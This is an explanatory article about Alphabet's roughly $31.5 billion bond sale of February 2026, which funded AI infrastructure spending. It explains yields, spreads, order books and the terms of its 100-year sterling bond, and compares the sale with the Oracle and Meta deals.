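# Alphabet's $32 billion bond sale of February 2026 and its 100-year bond

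## How companies borrow through bonds, and where Alphabet stood in February 2026

On 9 and 10 February 2026 Alphabet, the parent company of Google, borrowed about $31.5 billion by selling bonds in US dollars, sterling and Swiss francs. Five days before the first sale, its executives had announced that it would roughly double its spending on data centres and computer equipment to expand its capacity for artificial intelligence (AI). One of the sterling bonds, for £1 billion, falls due in 2126. No technology company had sold a 100-year bond since Motorola in 1997, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026).

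### What a bond is and what it yields

A bond, or note, is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. The borrower promises to pay interest at set intervals and to repay the loan on a fixed date.

Unlike shareholders, bondholders receive only interest and repayment, however profitable the company becomes, according to *What Are Corporate Bonds?*, a guide for small investors from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. If Alphabet's AI spending returns ten times its cost, the gain goes to its shareholders. In return, Alphabet has to pay its lenders in bad years as well as good ones, and in a bankruptcy they come ahead of the shareholders. Lenders therefore have much more reason to care about how badly the company might do than how well.

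A bond's face value is the amount the borrower repays at the end, and its coupon is the yearly interest as a percentage of face value. If a bond has a face value of 100 and a coupon of 5%, the holder collects 5 a year. The face value and coupon are fixed for the life of the bond, but the price changes, so an investor might buy this bond for 95.

A buyer who pays 95 still collects 5 a year, which is 5.26% of the price. Charles Schwab's *Understanding Bond Yield Measurements* calls this percentage the current yield and shows the same calculation for a $1,000 bond. The buyer also gets back 100 at the end, and that gain of 5 raises the return further.

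How far above depends on how long the buyer has to wait for that last gain. The usual measure is the yield to maturity, which FINRA's *Understanding Bond Yield and Return*, from the body that oversees American brokers, defines as the discount rate at which all the future payments add up to today's price. If the bond has ten years left and pays once a year, the yield *y* is the number that solves

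95 = 5/(1 + *y*) + 5/(1 + *y*)² + … + 5/(1 + *y*)¹⁰ + 100/(1 + *y*)¹⁰

which comes to about 5.67%. With one year left the yield would be 10.5%, because 95 turns into 105 within twelve months. With a hundred years left it would be 5.26%, practically the same as the current yield: an extra 5 that arrives in a century is worth next to nothing today. When investors speak of a bond's yield without further qualification, they normally mean the yield to maturity.

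The same arithmetic explains why prices fall when yields rise. The SEC gives the example of a ten-year bond with a 4% coupon, which yields 4% at a price of 100, 5.31% at 90 and 2.84% at 110. If new bonds of similar quality start to offer 5.31%, the old bond's price has to fall to about 90 to attract buyers.

The bondholder bears that loss. The borrower keeps paying the coupon it agreed to at the start, so a lower bond price doesn't make the money it has already raised more expensive. If the company borrows again while yields are still higher, investors will expect the higher yield on the new debt.

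### Spreads, ratings and tranches

The yield on a company's bond is the yield on a government bond of similar length plus a spread, the extra yield investors want for lending to a company instead. The government is the United States for a dollar bond and the United Kingdom, whose bonds are called gilts, for a sterling bond. Spreads are small, so traders measure them in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

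*PIPELINE* (2026), from the market news service MNI, listed the three-year note in Alphabet's dollar sale at 27 basis points over US government debt and the 40-year note at 95. Someone who put $10,000 into the three-year note would earn about $27 a year more than from lending the same sum to the US government. The note's coupon was 3.7%, so nearly all of it was the going rate on government debt. Borrowing can therefore be cheap relative to government debt and still carry a high interest rate, if governments are paying one too.

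Much of the spread depends on how likely investors think the company is to default. Rating agencies sell opinions on that risk as letter grades. Moody's rates Alphabet Aa2, the third-highest grade on its scale, and S&P rates it AA+, the second-highest on its scale. Both grades are far above the cutoff for investment-grade debt, which matters because many funds have rules that limit how much debt they can hold below it.

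The reasons S&P Global Ratings gave for its rating in *Alphabet Inc.'s Proposed Senior Unsecured Notes Rated 'AA+'* (April 2025) included Alphabet's position in search and video advertising, its growing cloud business, its operating record, and cash several times larger than its debt. Alphabet took on most of the debt it owed by February 2026 after that assessment. A rating is also only an opinion about the risk of default, so an investor can agree with S&P's reasoning and still think that 27 basis points is too little compensation.

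Large borrowers usually divide a loan into several bonds, called tranches, each with its own repayment date and interest rate. Alphabet sold seventeen tranches, with seven in dollars, five in sterling and five in francs. Dividing the loan spreads out the repayments and lets a company reach lenders with different needs. Bloomberg reported that the range of dates and currencies attracted asset managers and hedge funds as well as the pension funds and insurers that prefer longer debt.

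Banks run the sale, and even a big one can be over in a day. They announce the tranches with a suggested spread for each, gather investors' bids into an order book, narrow the spread if the bids far exceed the amount for sale, and then fix the final terms. Alphabet's *Preliminary Prospectus Supplement* (2026) for the sterling notes, dated 10 February, was written before that last step. It leaves the amounts, coupons and dates blank, except for the first two digits of the maturity years, which are "20" for four of the notes and "21" for one.

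The notes are "senior unsecured" debt, meaning that they are not secured by specific assets such as buildings or servers. Their holders rank equally with Alphabet's other ordinary lenders and rely on the business as a whole for repayment.

### Alphabet's business and its spending forecast

Alphabet had revenue of $402.8 billion in 2025, 15% more than the year before, and an operating profit of $129.0 billion, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*). Advertising brought in 73% of the revenue, most of it from Google's search engine. Google Cloud, which rents computing power and software to other organisations, brought in $58.7 billion and grew by 36%. Lenders to Alphabet were therefore relying mainly on its advertising business, even though the talk in February was mostly about AI.

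Alphabet had only recently begun to borrow on this scale. In May and November 2025 it sold $22.5 billion of dollar notes and €13.25 billion of euro notes. By Bloomberg's count, it was the biggest borrower in the euro market that year. The two rounds raised $37.3 billion after costs. The February 2026 sale totaled more than four-fifths of that amount in two days.

In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) on 4 February, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors they expected capital expenditure of $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026. Capital expenditure is spending on assets that last for years, which for Alphabet means mostly data centres and the machines inside them. The company had spent $52.5 billion in 2024 and $91.4 billion in 2025, so the forecast was about double the 2025 figure and more than three times the 2024 figure.

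Alphabet's capital expenditure was 15% of its revenue in 2024 and 23% in 2025. If revenue grew by another 15% in 2026, spending in the middle of the forecast range would be about 39% of revenue.

Ashkenazi said the money was for computing power for Google DeepMind, the group's AI laboratory, for Google's own products, and for cloud customers, as well as for investments in smaller ventures. About 60% of the money spent on technical infrastructure had gone to servers, and the rest to data centres and networking equipment. The case for spending more rested largely on demand that Alphabet could not yet meet. Google Cloud's backlog, the business that customers had committed to but Google had not yet delivered, stood at $240 billion at the end of 2025, up 55% in three months.

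Pichai nevertheless expected Alphabet to be short of capacity throughout 2026. He told analysts that the capacity available in any year depends on what the company spent in earlier years. Even a very profitable company might want outside money, partly because it has to pay for land, buildings and chips well before they bring in revenue.

Mark Shmulik, an analyst at Bernstein, asked on the call whether Alphabet had a target for operating income or free cash flow (the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure). Ashkenazi named no figure, but said the company weighed the likely return on each investment and wanted to keep "a very healthy financial position". That may be a reasonable answer for shareholders, though a lender might have preferred a number.

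Fortune (2026) presented Alphabet as the latest company whose investors worry that spending on this scale will not earn an adequate return. Alphabet filed its annual report on 5 February, so anyone who bought the bonds the following week had a full set of accounts as well as the same forecast that shareholders had.

### The timetable and the total

Alphabet sold the dollar bonds first, on Monday 9 February. That day its lawyers, Cleary Gottlieb, gave notice in *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) that sterling and franc sales might follow, and both took place on the Tuesday. Investors pay at settlement, which came a few days after the terms were fixed for the dollar and sterling notes and about three weeks after for the franc notes. The sterling and franc dates and amounts below come from Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055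 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026).

| Currency | Date of sale | Scheduled settlement | Face value | Value in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US dollars | 9 February | 13 February | $20 billion | $20.0 billion |
| Sterling | 10 February | 13 February | £5.5 billion | about $7.5 billion |
| Swiss francs | 10 February | about 3 March | CHF 3.055 billion | about $4.0 billion |
| Total | | | | about $31.5 billion |

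The sterling amount uses Bloomberg's conversion to dollars. Bloomberg also valued a round CHF 3 billion at $3.9 billion, and at the same exchange rate CHF 3.055 billion is just under $4.0 billion. Semafor's *Google goes long with 100-year bond* (2026) gives the same total, split into $20 billion at home and $11.5 billion abroad. Bloomberg's headline figure of "almost $32 billion" and Semafor's "nearly $32 billion" are this total, rounded up. The total is the bonds' combined face value, and Alphabet would have received slightly less after paying the banks.

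Cleary Gottlieb described the purpose of the bond sale as "general corporate purposes", possibly including the repayment of older debt. This is standard wording that lets the company use the money for almost anything. Alphabet did not tie the money to data centres, so the link between the bonds and its AI spending is an inference from their timing and size. The inference is fair, but borrowed cash mixes with the rest of a company's money, and Alphabet had other large uses for it, including a $32 billion purchase of the security company Wiz that it expected to complete in 2026.

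Observers interpreted the sale in very different ways. Semafor called Alphabet's debt "really cheap", which fits the view that a strong company was taking good terms while they were available. Alex Ralph, who helps run a bond fund at Nedgroup Investments, told Bloomberg that 100-year bonds tend to appear when a market is at its peak, which would make the sale a sign of excess. A simpler explanation is that British pension funds and insurers want very long bonds, and few companies can sell them.

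## The $20 billion dollar sale and its order book

Alphabet sold $20 billion of dollar notes on the first day, almost two-thirds of the $32 billion total. Orders passed $100 billion at their peak, and Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Embarks on Global Bond Spree to Fund Record Spending* (2026) reported that evening that investors "can't seem to get enough." The sale clearly went well, but the $100 billion may overstate demand, because investors in a popular sale ask for more than they want and can withdraw before the terms are final.

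### The seven notes

Cleary Gottlieb announced the amounts and coupons below. Colin Bysouth's *New Issue Performance* (2026), a table of recent bond sales from the broker ADMISI, gives the prices and spreads. The yields follow from the coupons and prices, and the spreads are in basis points.

| Due in February | Amount | Coupon | Price at sale | Yield at sale | Spread at sale | Spread on 13 February |
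|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $2.5 billion | 3.700% | 99.637 | 3.83% | 27 | 21.7 |
| 2031 | $3 billion | 4.100% | 99.673 | 4.17% | 43 | 40.3 |
| 2033 | $3 billion | 4.400% | 99.428 | 4.50% | 53 | 50.0 |
| 2036 | $4.25 billion | 4.800% | 99.795 | 4.83% | 63 | 59.3 |
| 2046 | $1.5 billion | 5.500% | 99.484 | 5.54% | 75 | 73.8 |
| 2056 | $4 billion | 5.650% | 99.656 | 5.67% | 83 | 82.7 |
| 2066 | $1.75 billion | 5.750% | 99.317 | 5.79% | 95 | 94.1 |

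All seven notes sold for slightly less than face value, so Alphabet received about $19.92 billion before the banks' fees. It owes about $961 million a year in interest on the notes until the 2029 note falls due.

Lenders wanted a larger spread on the longer notes, as they usually do. The US government sells no bonds longer than 30 years, so banks measure the spreads on both 30-year and 40-year notes against the 30-year government bond. The 12-basis-point difference in spread between the 2056 and 2066 notes is therefore all the extra yield that lenders got for lending to Alphabet for another ten years.

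"They paid very, very skinny spreads," John Atkins, who edits US bond coverage at the data firm PitchBook, said in Axios' *Google and Big Tech are on a borrowing spree* (2026). The spreads were small relative to US government bonds, known as Treasuries, but look less remarkable beside other companies' sales that week. Thermo Fisher, a maker of laboratory equipment, borrowed for ten years on the same day at 70 basis points, compared with Alphabet's 63. Disney, which Moody's rates three grades lower than Alphabet, paid 58 basis points for ten years that week, and 40 for five years, compared with Alphabet's 43.

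Size may explain part of the gap. Disney wanted to borrow $4 billion and Alphabet several times as much, so Alphabet had to find many more buyers than those who would have accepted the lowest spread.

### From price talk to allocation

Six banks led the sale, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan. Alphabet's filing listed up to seven notes but gave no total amount, according to Jaspreet Singh of Reuters. That let the company choose the amount after seeing the bids.

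By 10.30 that morning in New York, people with direct knowledge of the plans had told reporters that Alphabet wanted to raise about $15 billion. The banks were suggesting a spread of about 120 basis points on the 40-year note, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Looks to Raise About $15 Billion From US Bond Sale* (2026). Banks usually set this first suggestion, called initial price talk, higher than the spread they expect to end with, because a higher spread attracts orders.

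Investors then place orders, and some state the lowest spread they would accept. If the orders far exceed the amount for sale, the banks lower the spread and see which investors keep their orders.

The banks had set the final terms by early afternoon. At 1.11 pm, less than three hours after the first report of the plan, MNI listed a final size of $20 billion and a final spread for every note. Orders had peaked at more than $100 billion, and the spread on the 40-year note had fallen to 95 basis points, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Set to Raise $20 Billion From US Dollar Bond Sale* (2026).

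Alphabet received more bids than it needed, which let it borrow more and at a lower rate. It borrowed $5 billion more than the reported plan, and the cut of 25 basis points from the opening suggestion on the 40-year note saves it about $4.4 million a year, or $175 million over the note's life.

Oracle's $25 billion sale a week earlier shows the later steps in more detail, because Informa Connect's *Big Volume From a Thin Calendar* (2026) reports the terms at each stage. The banks opened Oracle's ten-year note at around 175 basis points, lowered their guidance to 145, and then "launched" $5 billion of it at 145. A launch fixes the size and the spread, but the yield can still change because Treasury yields keep moving through the day.

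Finally, the banks calculated the note's yield by adding 1.45 percentage points to the Treasury yield at that moment, about 4.28%, which gave 5.729%. To produce that yield, they gave the note a coupon of 5.70% and a price of 99.782.

The banks then decide how much each investor gets. If Alphabet's orders had stayed at $100 billion, investors would have received an average of 20 cents of notes for each dollar requested. But banks tend to favour investors they expect to keep the notes, such as insurers and pension funds, over those likely to sell within days.

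### Why investors order more than they want

Investors know that the banks will cut their orders, so they ask for more than they want. A fund that wants $50 million of a note and expects to receive a fifth of its order has good reason to ask for $250 million.

When many funds do this, total orders grow without anyone wanting to lend more. Suppose investors want to buy $40 billion of bonds in a $20 billion sale. If they all order what they want and the banks fill the same share of every order, each fund receives half of what it wants. If only one fund doubled its order, it would receive roughly the full amount, so every fund has a reason to double. If they all do, each still receives half of what it wants, but the order book reaches $80 billion, four times the size of the sale and twice the real demand.

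Overbidding is risky because, if enough other investors withdraw, the banks may fill the whole order, and the fund that wanted $50 million of bonds has to buy $250 million. Funds will therefore exaggerate only when they feel sure that a sale is going well. An inflated order book is decent evidence of that confidence, but the confidence is partly about Alphabet and partly about how other investors will behave.

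Bidders would also have had to find $100 billion for one company's notes in a single day, and many probably could not have paid for their full orders without selling something else. US funds that buy investment-grade bonds took in $4.3 billion of new money in the week to 11 February, according to BondbloX's *The Week That Was* (2026). Alphabet accounted for half of the $40.3 billion of investment-grade bonds sold in the US market that week. Buyers had much more than the $4.3 billion available, because insurers and pension funds also buy these bonds and existing funds have interest and repayments to reinvest.

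The figure came from unnamed people, and Reuters said it could not verify Bloomberg's reports. Most people who can see an order book during a sale work for the banks or the borrower, who want the sale to look popular, so they have no reason to prefer a smaller number when a larger one is available.

### Peak orders and final orders

The larger number is usually the peak. As the banks lower the spread, some investors reduce their orders and others withdraw them. Oracle's orders fell 16%, from a peak of $129.45 billion to a final $108.64 billion, while the banks cut the spread on each of its fixed-rate notes by 30 basis points.

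The drop varied greatly by maturity. Orders for Oracle's three-year fixed-rate note barely fell, from $12.2 billion to $12.05 billion, while orders for the 20-year note fell by about a third and those for the 40-year note by more than a quarter. Many bidders for the longest debt evidently wanted it only at close to the opening spread.

Bloomberg reported that orders for Alphabet's dollar notes peaked at $100 billion. Bysouth's table shows the ratio of orders to notes sold for many of that week's bonds, but not for Alphabet's dollar notes. If Alphabet's orders fell from their peak in the same proportion as Oracle's, about $84 billion remained at the end, or 4.2 times the amount sold.

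The order book may have shrunk less. When Alphabet sold a three-year euro note in November 2025, the banks cut the spread by 35 basis points and orders stayed at their peak of €2.75 billion, according to Informa Connect's *Reverse Yankees drive second biggest week ever*. But that was a short note, and Oracle's short notes also lost few orders.

Orders of four or five times the amount sold are not unusual. In one week of February 2024, 18 investment-grade companies sold $37 billion of bonds, and orders came to 4.64 times that amount even after falling from their peaks, according to Jacques's *IG Weekly Wrap Up* (2024).

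Small sales often have much higher ratios of orders to notes sold than large ones. GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, sold $2.6 billion of notes on the same day as Oracle and drew orders for 8.2 times that amount. In the week of Alphabet's sale, the drug distributor Cencora had ratios between 4.5 and 8 on its five notes. Moody's rates Cencora five grades below Alphabet, and Cencora paid a spread of 48 basis points to borrow for three years, compared with Alphabet's 27. Disney had some of the week's lower ratios, between 2.2 and 3, on the notes that sold at smaller spreads than Alphabet's. Among these borrowers, a higher ratio did not indicate better credit quality or a smaller spread.

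Alphabet's order book supports the narrower claim that demand at these spreads comfortably exceeded $20 billion, and that the company could probably have sold a good deal more at the opening spreads.

### What the price adds

Prices are better evidence of demand than orders, because an investor who accepts a lower spread gives up income. The 25-basis-point drop in the spread on Alphabet's 40-year note might therefore seem to be stronger evidence than the orders.

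Most investment-grade sales end at a lower spread than they started with, as Advisor Perspectives' *Alphabet Seeking $25 Billion Bond Sale* (2026) noted. Jacques put the average cut at 24.5 basis points in 2023 and 26.1 in the first weeks of 2024, so Alphabet's was about normal. The size of the cut also depends on where the banks choose to start. If they had opened the 40-year note at 130 basis points and finished at the same 95, the cut would have been larger, but Alphabet would have paid the same.

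The new-issue concession avoids this problem. It is the extra yield on a new bond compared with the same borrower's existing bonds, and Newsquawk's *Alphabet (GOOG) files for ten-part notes offering of up to USD 25bln* describes it as the best sign of lenders' appetite. Analysts estimate it by taking the spread on an existing bond with a similar repayment date, adjusting for the difference in dates, and comparing the result with the spread on the new bond.

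Oracle had a bond due in September 2035 that was trading at a spread of 140 basis points. Informa Connect estimated a fair spread of 145 for the new ten-year note because it would run slightly longer. Oracle sold the note at 145, so the concession was zero. The average concession across Oracle's seven fixed-rate notes was minus 0.86 basis points, so buyers accepted slightly less than the old bonds offered.

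Oracle's sale also shows that the cut from the opening price can be misleading. The company's existing ten-year bonds had traded at a spread of close to 175 basis points before it announced its funding plan, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *Oracle clears the supply cloud with record demand* (2026). The plan included raising about half of the money from shareholders, and spreads on the existing bonds fell by around 30 basis points in response. The banks still opened the new note at about 175, so much of the 30-point cut on the day of the sale only brought it into line with the existing bonds.

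The change in spreads after the sale is a rough substitute for the concession on Alphabet's dollar notes. If the banks had sold the notes too cheaply, the notes' spreads should have fallen once trading began. By Friday 13 February, when buyers had to pay, the spread on the three-year note had fallen by 5.3 basis points. Spreads on the five-, seven- and ten-year notes had fallen by roughly 3 or 4 basis points, and those on the three longest notes by about 1 or less.

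Buyers of the long notes did make money that week, but nearly all of the gain came from a fall in Treasury yields, which lifted other long dollar bonds as well. The 2066 note rose from 99.317 to 100.84 in four days, which corresponds to a fall in yield of about 10 basis points. Only 0.9 basis points of that came from a narrower spread.

These small moves are hard to reconcile with $80 billion of unfilled demand. An investor who wanted $250 million of the 40-year note at 95 basis points and received $50 million could have bought the rest from other holders during the week. If many investors had tried to, they would have pushed the spread well below 94. Some probably did try to buy more of the three-year note. Even on that note, Alphabet lost little by not asking for a lower spread, because 5.3 basis points on $2.5 billion is about $1.3 million a year.

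The same moves suggest that Alphabet priced the sale well. Spreads on all seven notes fell slightly, so buyers had no immediate reason to regret lending, but the falls were too small to suggest that Alphabet had paid far too much interest.

### The Meta and Oracle order books

The sale was Alphabet's largest in dollars at the time. The previous one, in November 2025, raised $17.5 billion. Davis Polk's *Alphabet $25 billion notes offering* describes a larger sale in August 2026.

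Other companies had sold more bonds at once and drawn more orders. Oracle's $25 billion sale a week earlier was the largest corporate bond sale of the year up to then, according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Bond Sales Reach $1 Trillion at Their Fastest Pace Ever* (2026). Meta sold $30 billion in October 2025, which Singh called the largest investment-grade sale not tied to a merger or acquisition. Sales that fund takeovers have been larger still. The pharmacy company CVS borrowed $40 billion in 2018 to help buy the insurer Aetna, and held the record for orders until Meta broke it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Jumbo Bond Sale Draws Record $125 Billion of Orders* (2025).

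| Sale | Amount sold | Reported orders | Orders per dollar sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVS, 2018 | $40 billion | $120 billion | 3.0 |
| Oracle, September 2025 | $18 billion | nearly $88 billion | 4.9 |
| Meta, October 2025 | $30 billion | $125 billion | 4.2 |
| Oracle, February 2026 | $25 billion | $129 billion | 5.2 |
| Alphabet, February 2026 | $20 billion | over $100 billion | over 5 |
| Meta, April 2026 | $25 billion | $96 billion | 3.8 |

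Oracle had the largest order book in the table and paid far more to borrow than Alphabet did a week later. Its spread was 115 basis points on five-year debt, compared with Alphabet's 43, and 195 on 40-year debt, compared with 95. Oracle is rated BBB, near the bottom of investment grade. TwentyFour pointed out that US companies in that category were paying about 95 basis points on average when Oracle offered 145 on its ten-year note. That high return for its rating gave investors a good reason to place large orders for Oracle's debt, even if they didn't think it especially safe.

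Meta sold its bonds on a day when its shares fell as much as 14% after it reported its planned spending on AI. Treasury & Risk's *Meta Defies AI Spending Gloom with Bond Sale* (2025) presented the record orders as a sign that bond investors were looking past worries about that spending.

The prices don't quite support that. An older Meta bond, due in 2054, traded that day at a spread 10 basis points higher than the day before, according to PitchBook's *Meta completes $30B bond deal amid AI investment surge*. Investors were willing to lend Meta much more money, but they wanted a higher return. The orders still helped Meta raise the sale by $5 billion, as Hoffman reported in *US IG Wrap*.

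A full order book has also been a poor guide to how bonds trade after the sale. When Oracle borrowed $18 billion in September 2025, demand peaked at nearly $88 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second-Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025). Oracle's 30-year bonds sold at a spread of 125 basis points and were trading at 158 by 30 October. That increase alone would have lowered their price by between 4% and 5% in five weeks. By February, spreads had risen 60 to 80 basis points since the sale, according to TwentyFour.

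PitchBook linked the more cautious mood to the thin profit margins on Oracle's early AI cloud business. TwentyFour, which manages bond funds, thought instead that investors mainly feared a stream of further large sales and had few objections to the business itself. Neither problem was visible in the September orders, which recorded what investors were willing to request on one afternoon, before they had seen Oracle's margins or its next fundraising.

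Meta's return to the bond market in April 2026 is another reason to watch the price more closely than the order book. Its orders peaked at $96 billion for $25 billion of notes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026). Orders per dollar sold had fallen only from 4.2 to 3.8 since October, but Meta had to pay higher spreads on nearly every note.

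## The first sterling and Swiss franc bonds

Alphabet sold its first sterling and Swiss franc bonds on 10 February, the day after the dollar sale. Bloomberg called the sterling and franc sales the largest by a company in their respective markets.

### Ten notes in two currencies

Cleary Gottlieb announced the amounts and coupons of all ten notes, and Homburger (2026), Alphabet's Swiss law firm, also lists the five Swiss franc notes. Each figure in the interest column is the note's amount multiplied by its coupon.

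| Sterling notes due | Amount | Coupon | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | £750 million | 4.125% | £30.9 million |
| 2032 | £1.25 billion | 4.625% | £57.8 million |
| 2041 | £1.25 billion | 5.500% | £68.8 million |
| 2058 | £1.25 billion | 5.875% | £73.4 million |
| 2126 | £1 billion | 6.125% | £61.3 million |
| Total | £5.5 billion | 5.31% on average | £292.2 million |

| Franc notes due | Amount | Coupon | Interest per year |
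|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | CHF 905 million | 0.4270% | CHF 3.9 million |
| 2032 | CHF 700 million | 0.8900% | CHF 6.2 million |
| 2036 | CHF 575 million | 1.2525% | CHF 7.2 million |
| 2041 | CHF 455 million | 1.5823% | CHF 7.2 million |
| 2051 | CHF 420 million | 1.8675% | CHF 7.8 million |
| Total | CHF 3.055 billion | 1.06% on average | CHF 32.3 million |

Alphabet used sterling mainly for long debt. Notes lasting 15 years or more made up 64% of the sterling sale, compared with 36% of the dollar sale and 29% of the franc sale.

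The franc notes have much lower coupons than the other bonds. Alphabet pays roughly $84 million a year in interest on the 100-year bond, which is worth about $1.4 billion. That is twice the interest on all the franc notes, which are worth about $4 billion. Swiss interest rates were much lower in general, with the central bank's rate at zero. But Alphabet also has to repay the notes in francs, so the low coupons alone don't show whether the loan was cheap.

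Alphabet's 2032 Swiss franc note appears to have had a larger spread over government debt than its comparable dollar notes. The day after the sale, the Swiss government sold bonds due in June 2032 at a yield of 0.198%, according to the Swiss Federal Finance Administration's *Issue result for Confederation bonds* (2026). Alphabet's 2032 franc note has a coupon of 0.89%. Borrowers usually round the coupon and adjust the price, so the unrounded franc coupons suggest that Alphabet sold these notes at about face value, where the yield equals the coupon. If so, the spread over Swiss government debt was about 69 basis points, compared with 43 on Alphabet's five-year dollar note and 53 on the seven-year one. The three-year sterling note also had a larger spread than its dollar equivalent, at 45 basis points against 27.

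The three American banks that arranged both sales worked with banks that knew the local investors: Barclays, HSBC and NatWest for the sterling notes, and BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank for the franc notes. Alphabet registered the sterling notes with the US Securities and Exchange Commission but not the franc notes. The banks bought the franc notes and then placed them with investors in Switzerland.

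### The terms of the 100-year bond

Alphabet sold the bond due in 2126 at 99.732% of face value, so it received £997.3 million before fees. The bond pays £61.25 million of interest once a year, which comes to £6.125 billion over the century, about six times the loan.

A Reuters report in RTÉ's *Alphabet sells rare 100-year bond to fund AI expansion as spending surges* gave the coupon as 6.125% and the yield as 6.05%. That looks like a mistake, because a bond that sells for less than its face value should yield more than its coupon. Both numbers are right, but they assume different payment dates. On yearly payments, which is how this bond works, the yield is 6.142%. Gilts pay interest every six months, so for comparison with gilts the term sheet also states the yield on a half-yearly basis, as 6.050%. Half of that is 3.025%, and money that earns 3.025% twice in a year grows by

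(1 + 0.03025)² − 1 = 6.142%

so the two yields describe the same return. Anyone who subtracts a gilt yield from 6.142% will overstate the spread by about 9 basis points.

The bond has no sinking fund, so Alphabet doesn't have to repay any of the £1 billion, or set money aside for it, before it falls due in 2126. Buyers had little reason to insist on a sinking fund, because at a yield of 6.142%, £1 billion due in a hundred years is worth about £2.6 million today. They paid the other £995 million or so for the interest.

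Alphabet can repay the bond early at any time, at a price that depends on gilt yields. Under this kind of clause, called a make-whole call, the borrower normally pays the higher of face value and the present value of the remaining payments, discounted at a gilt yield plus a small margin. If that discount rate were 3% soon after the sale, Alphabet would have to pay about £2 billion to cancel £1 billion of debt. So when interest rates fall, Alphabet gains little by replacing the bond with a cheaper one, and the lender keeps most of the benefit.

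Alphabet can repay the bond at face value, or "par", from August 2125, but this will save it very little because the bond will have only months left to run.

The company can also repay at par after certain changes in US tax law, and this clause could matter much more. If the United States began to tax the interest of foreign holders, Alphabet would have to make up the difference by paying what its preliminary prospectus calls "additional amounts". It would then have the right to repay the whole bond. If interest rates had fallen by then and the bond were trading at 150, its holders would get back 100 and lose a third of its market value. The risk in any one year is probably small, but Congress could change the law at any time during the bond's 100-year term.

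The minimum purchase is £100,000, and the prospectus limits the intended buyers in Britain and the European Economic Area to professional investors. Alphabet planned to list the notes on Nasdaq's bond exchange but kept the right to delist them at any time. Anyone who wants their money back before 2126 has to sell to another investor.

### What the 120 basis points measure

The 100-year bond sold at 1.2 percentage points above a gilt due in 2073, according to Alphabet's term sheet. That gilt yielded 4.850%, so the bond yielded 6.050%. Bloomberg reported the correct spread but named ten-year gilts as the benchmark by mistake. An earlier version of the story on Swissinfo gave the same spread "over gilts", without mentioning ten years, so a later edit probably introduced the error.

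A gap measured against a ten-year gilt would have been hard to interpret, because it would have combined the extra yield for lending to Alphabet with the extra yield investors often want for longer loans to any borrower.

Even the most suitable gilt is a poor match for the 100-year bond, because the British government has no 100-year debt. Barry Jones, chief investment officer at the pensions adviser Isio, told Pensions Expert that this made it hard to work out the spread a buyer would receive, because "there is no equivalent risk-free asset". The spread depends heavily on the benchmark used.

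| Compared with | Yield, half-yearly basis | Extra yield on the 100-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| Gilt due 2073 | 4.850% | 120 basis points |
| Gilt due 2057 | 5.291% | about 76 basis points |
| Alphabet's notes due 2058 | about 5.89% | about 16 basis points |

The 2073 gilt yielded 44 basis points less than the 2057 gilt, although longer bonds usually yield more. More than a third of the 120-basis-point spread therefore comes from using the 2073 gilt as the benchmark instead of the 2057 gilt. The 2073 gilt was issued when interest rates were much lower and has a coupon of only 1.125%, so it traded at less than a third of its face value. Bonds like this rise steeply in price when yields fall, and some buyers probably accept a lower yield in return.

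City AM's *Google's 100-year bond 'plays into' AI bubble fears* put the bond's yield 70 basis points above the 30-year gilt's. It used a yield of "roughly six per cent", which would explain why its figure is slightly below 76.

I would not treat either gilt spread as a clean measure of Alphabet's risk.

The 2058 notes are a better comparison because Alphabet sold them on the same day and in the same currency. The gap of 16 basis points mostly compensates lenders for waiting until 2126 instead of 2058 to be repaid.

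Alphabet paid about 16 basis points more on its 100-year sterling bond than on its 32-year one, or about £1,600 a year on £1 million. That was only slightly more than the 12 basis points it had added in the dollar sale to borrow for 40 years instead of 30.

The 100-year bond is less of a bargain for Alphabet than it looks, because about 85% of its price, in present value, is for interest due by 2058. The extra yield compensates buyers for uncertainty about the other 15%, which is for later payments.

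An investor who buys the 100-year bond earns a little more interest each year than one who buys the 2058 notes. If both reinvest their interest at the yield on the 2058 notes, the extra adds up to almost 15% of face value over the 32 years until Alphabet repays the notes. The buyer of the 100-year bond could therefore sell it in 2058 for about 85% of face value and still do as well as the investor who held the notes.

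Someone who bought the bond at 85 in 2058 would earn about 7.2% a year until 2126. So the February prices imply that lenders charged Alphabet roughly 7.2% for the years after 2058, well above the 6% or so for the years before. That rate is more reasonable for a loan to a technology company into the 22nd century than the 16 basis points suggest, though it may still be too low.

### Orders and records

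Investors ordered just under £30 billion of the sterling notes, according to GlobalCapital's *What Alphabet's 100 year bond tells us about the credit cycle* (2026), or about 5.4 times the amount sold. The 100-year bond drew £9.5 billion of those orders, City AM reported, and had the most orders relative to its size of the five notes. Orders for the other four were about 4.5 times their combined size, close to the ratio the dollar notes probably had after some bidders dropped out.

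Investors had even more reason to inflate their orders for the 100-year bond than for the dollar notes, because they could expect only about a tenth of what they requested. Still, Alphabet could very likely have sold more than £1 billion of the bond. Pension funds and insurers provided much of the demand.

Alphabet's sterling bond sale was the largest by a company. It raised 83% more than the previous record, set in 2016 when National Grid, the electricity and gas network operator, raised £3 billion in four parts. GlobalCapital went further than Bloomberg, calling Alphabet's sale the largest in sterling by any borrower other than the British government and reporting that it also had the largest order book.

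In Switzerland, Alphabet's bond sale was CHF 55 million larger than a CHF 3 billion sale by the drug company Roche. Alphabet first sought at least CHF 2.45 billion, according to Howes in *Swiss Franc All-time Highs on Alphabet Bond Offer*, and passed Roche only because it increased the sale.

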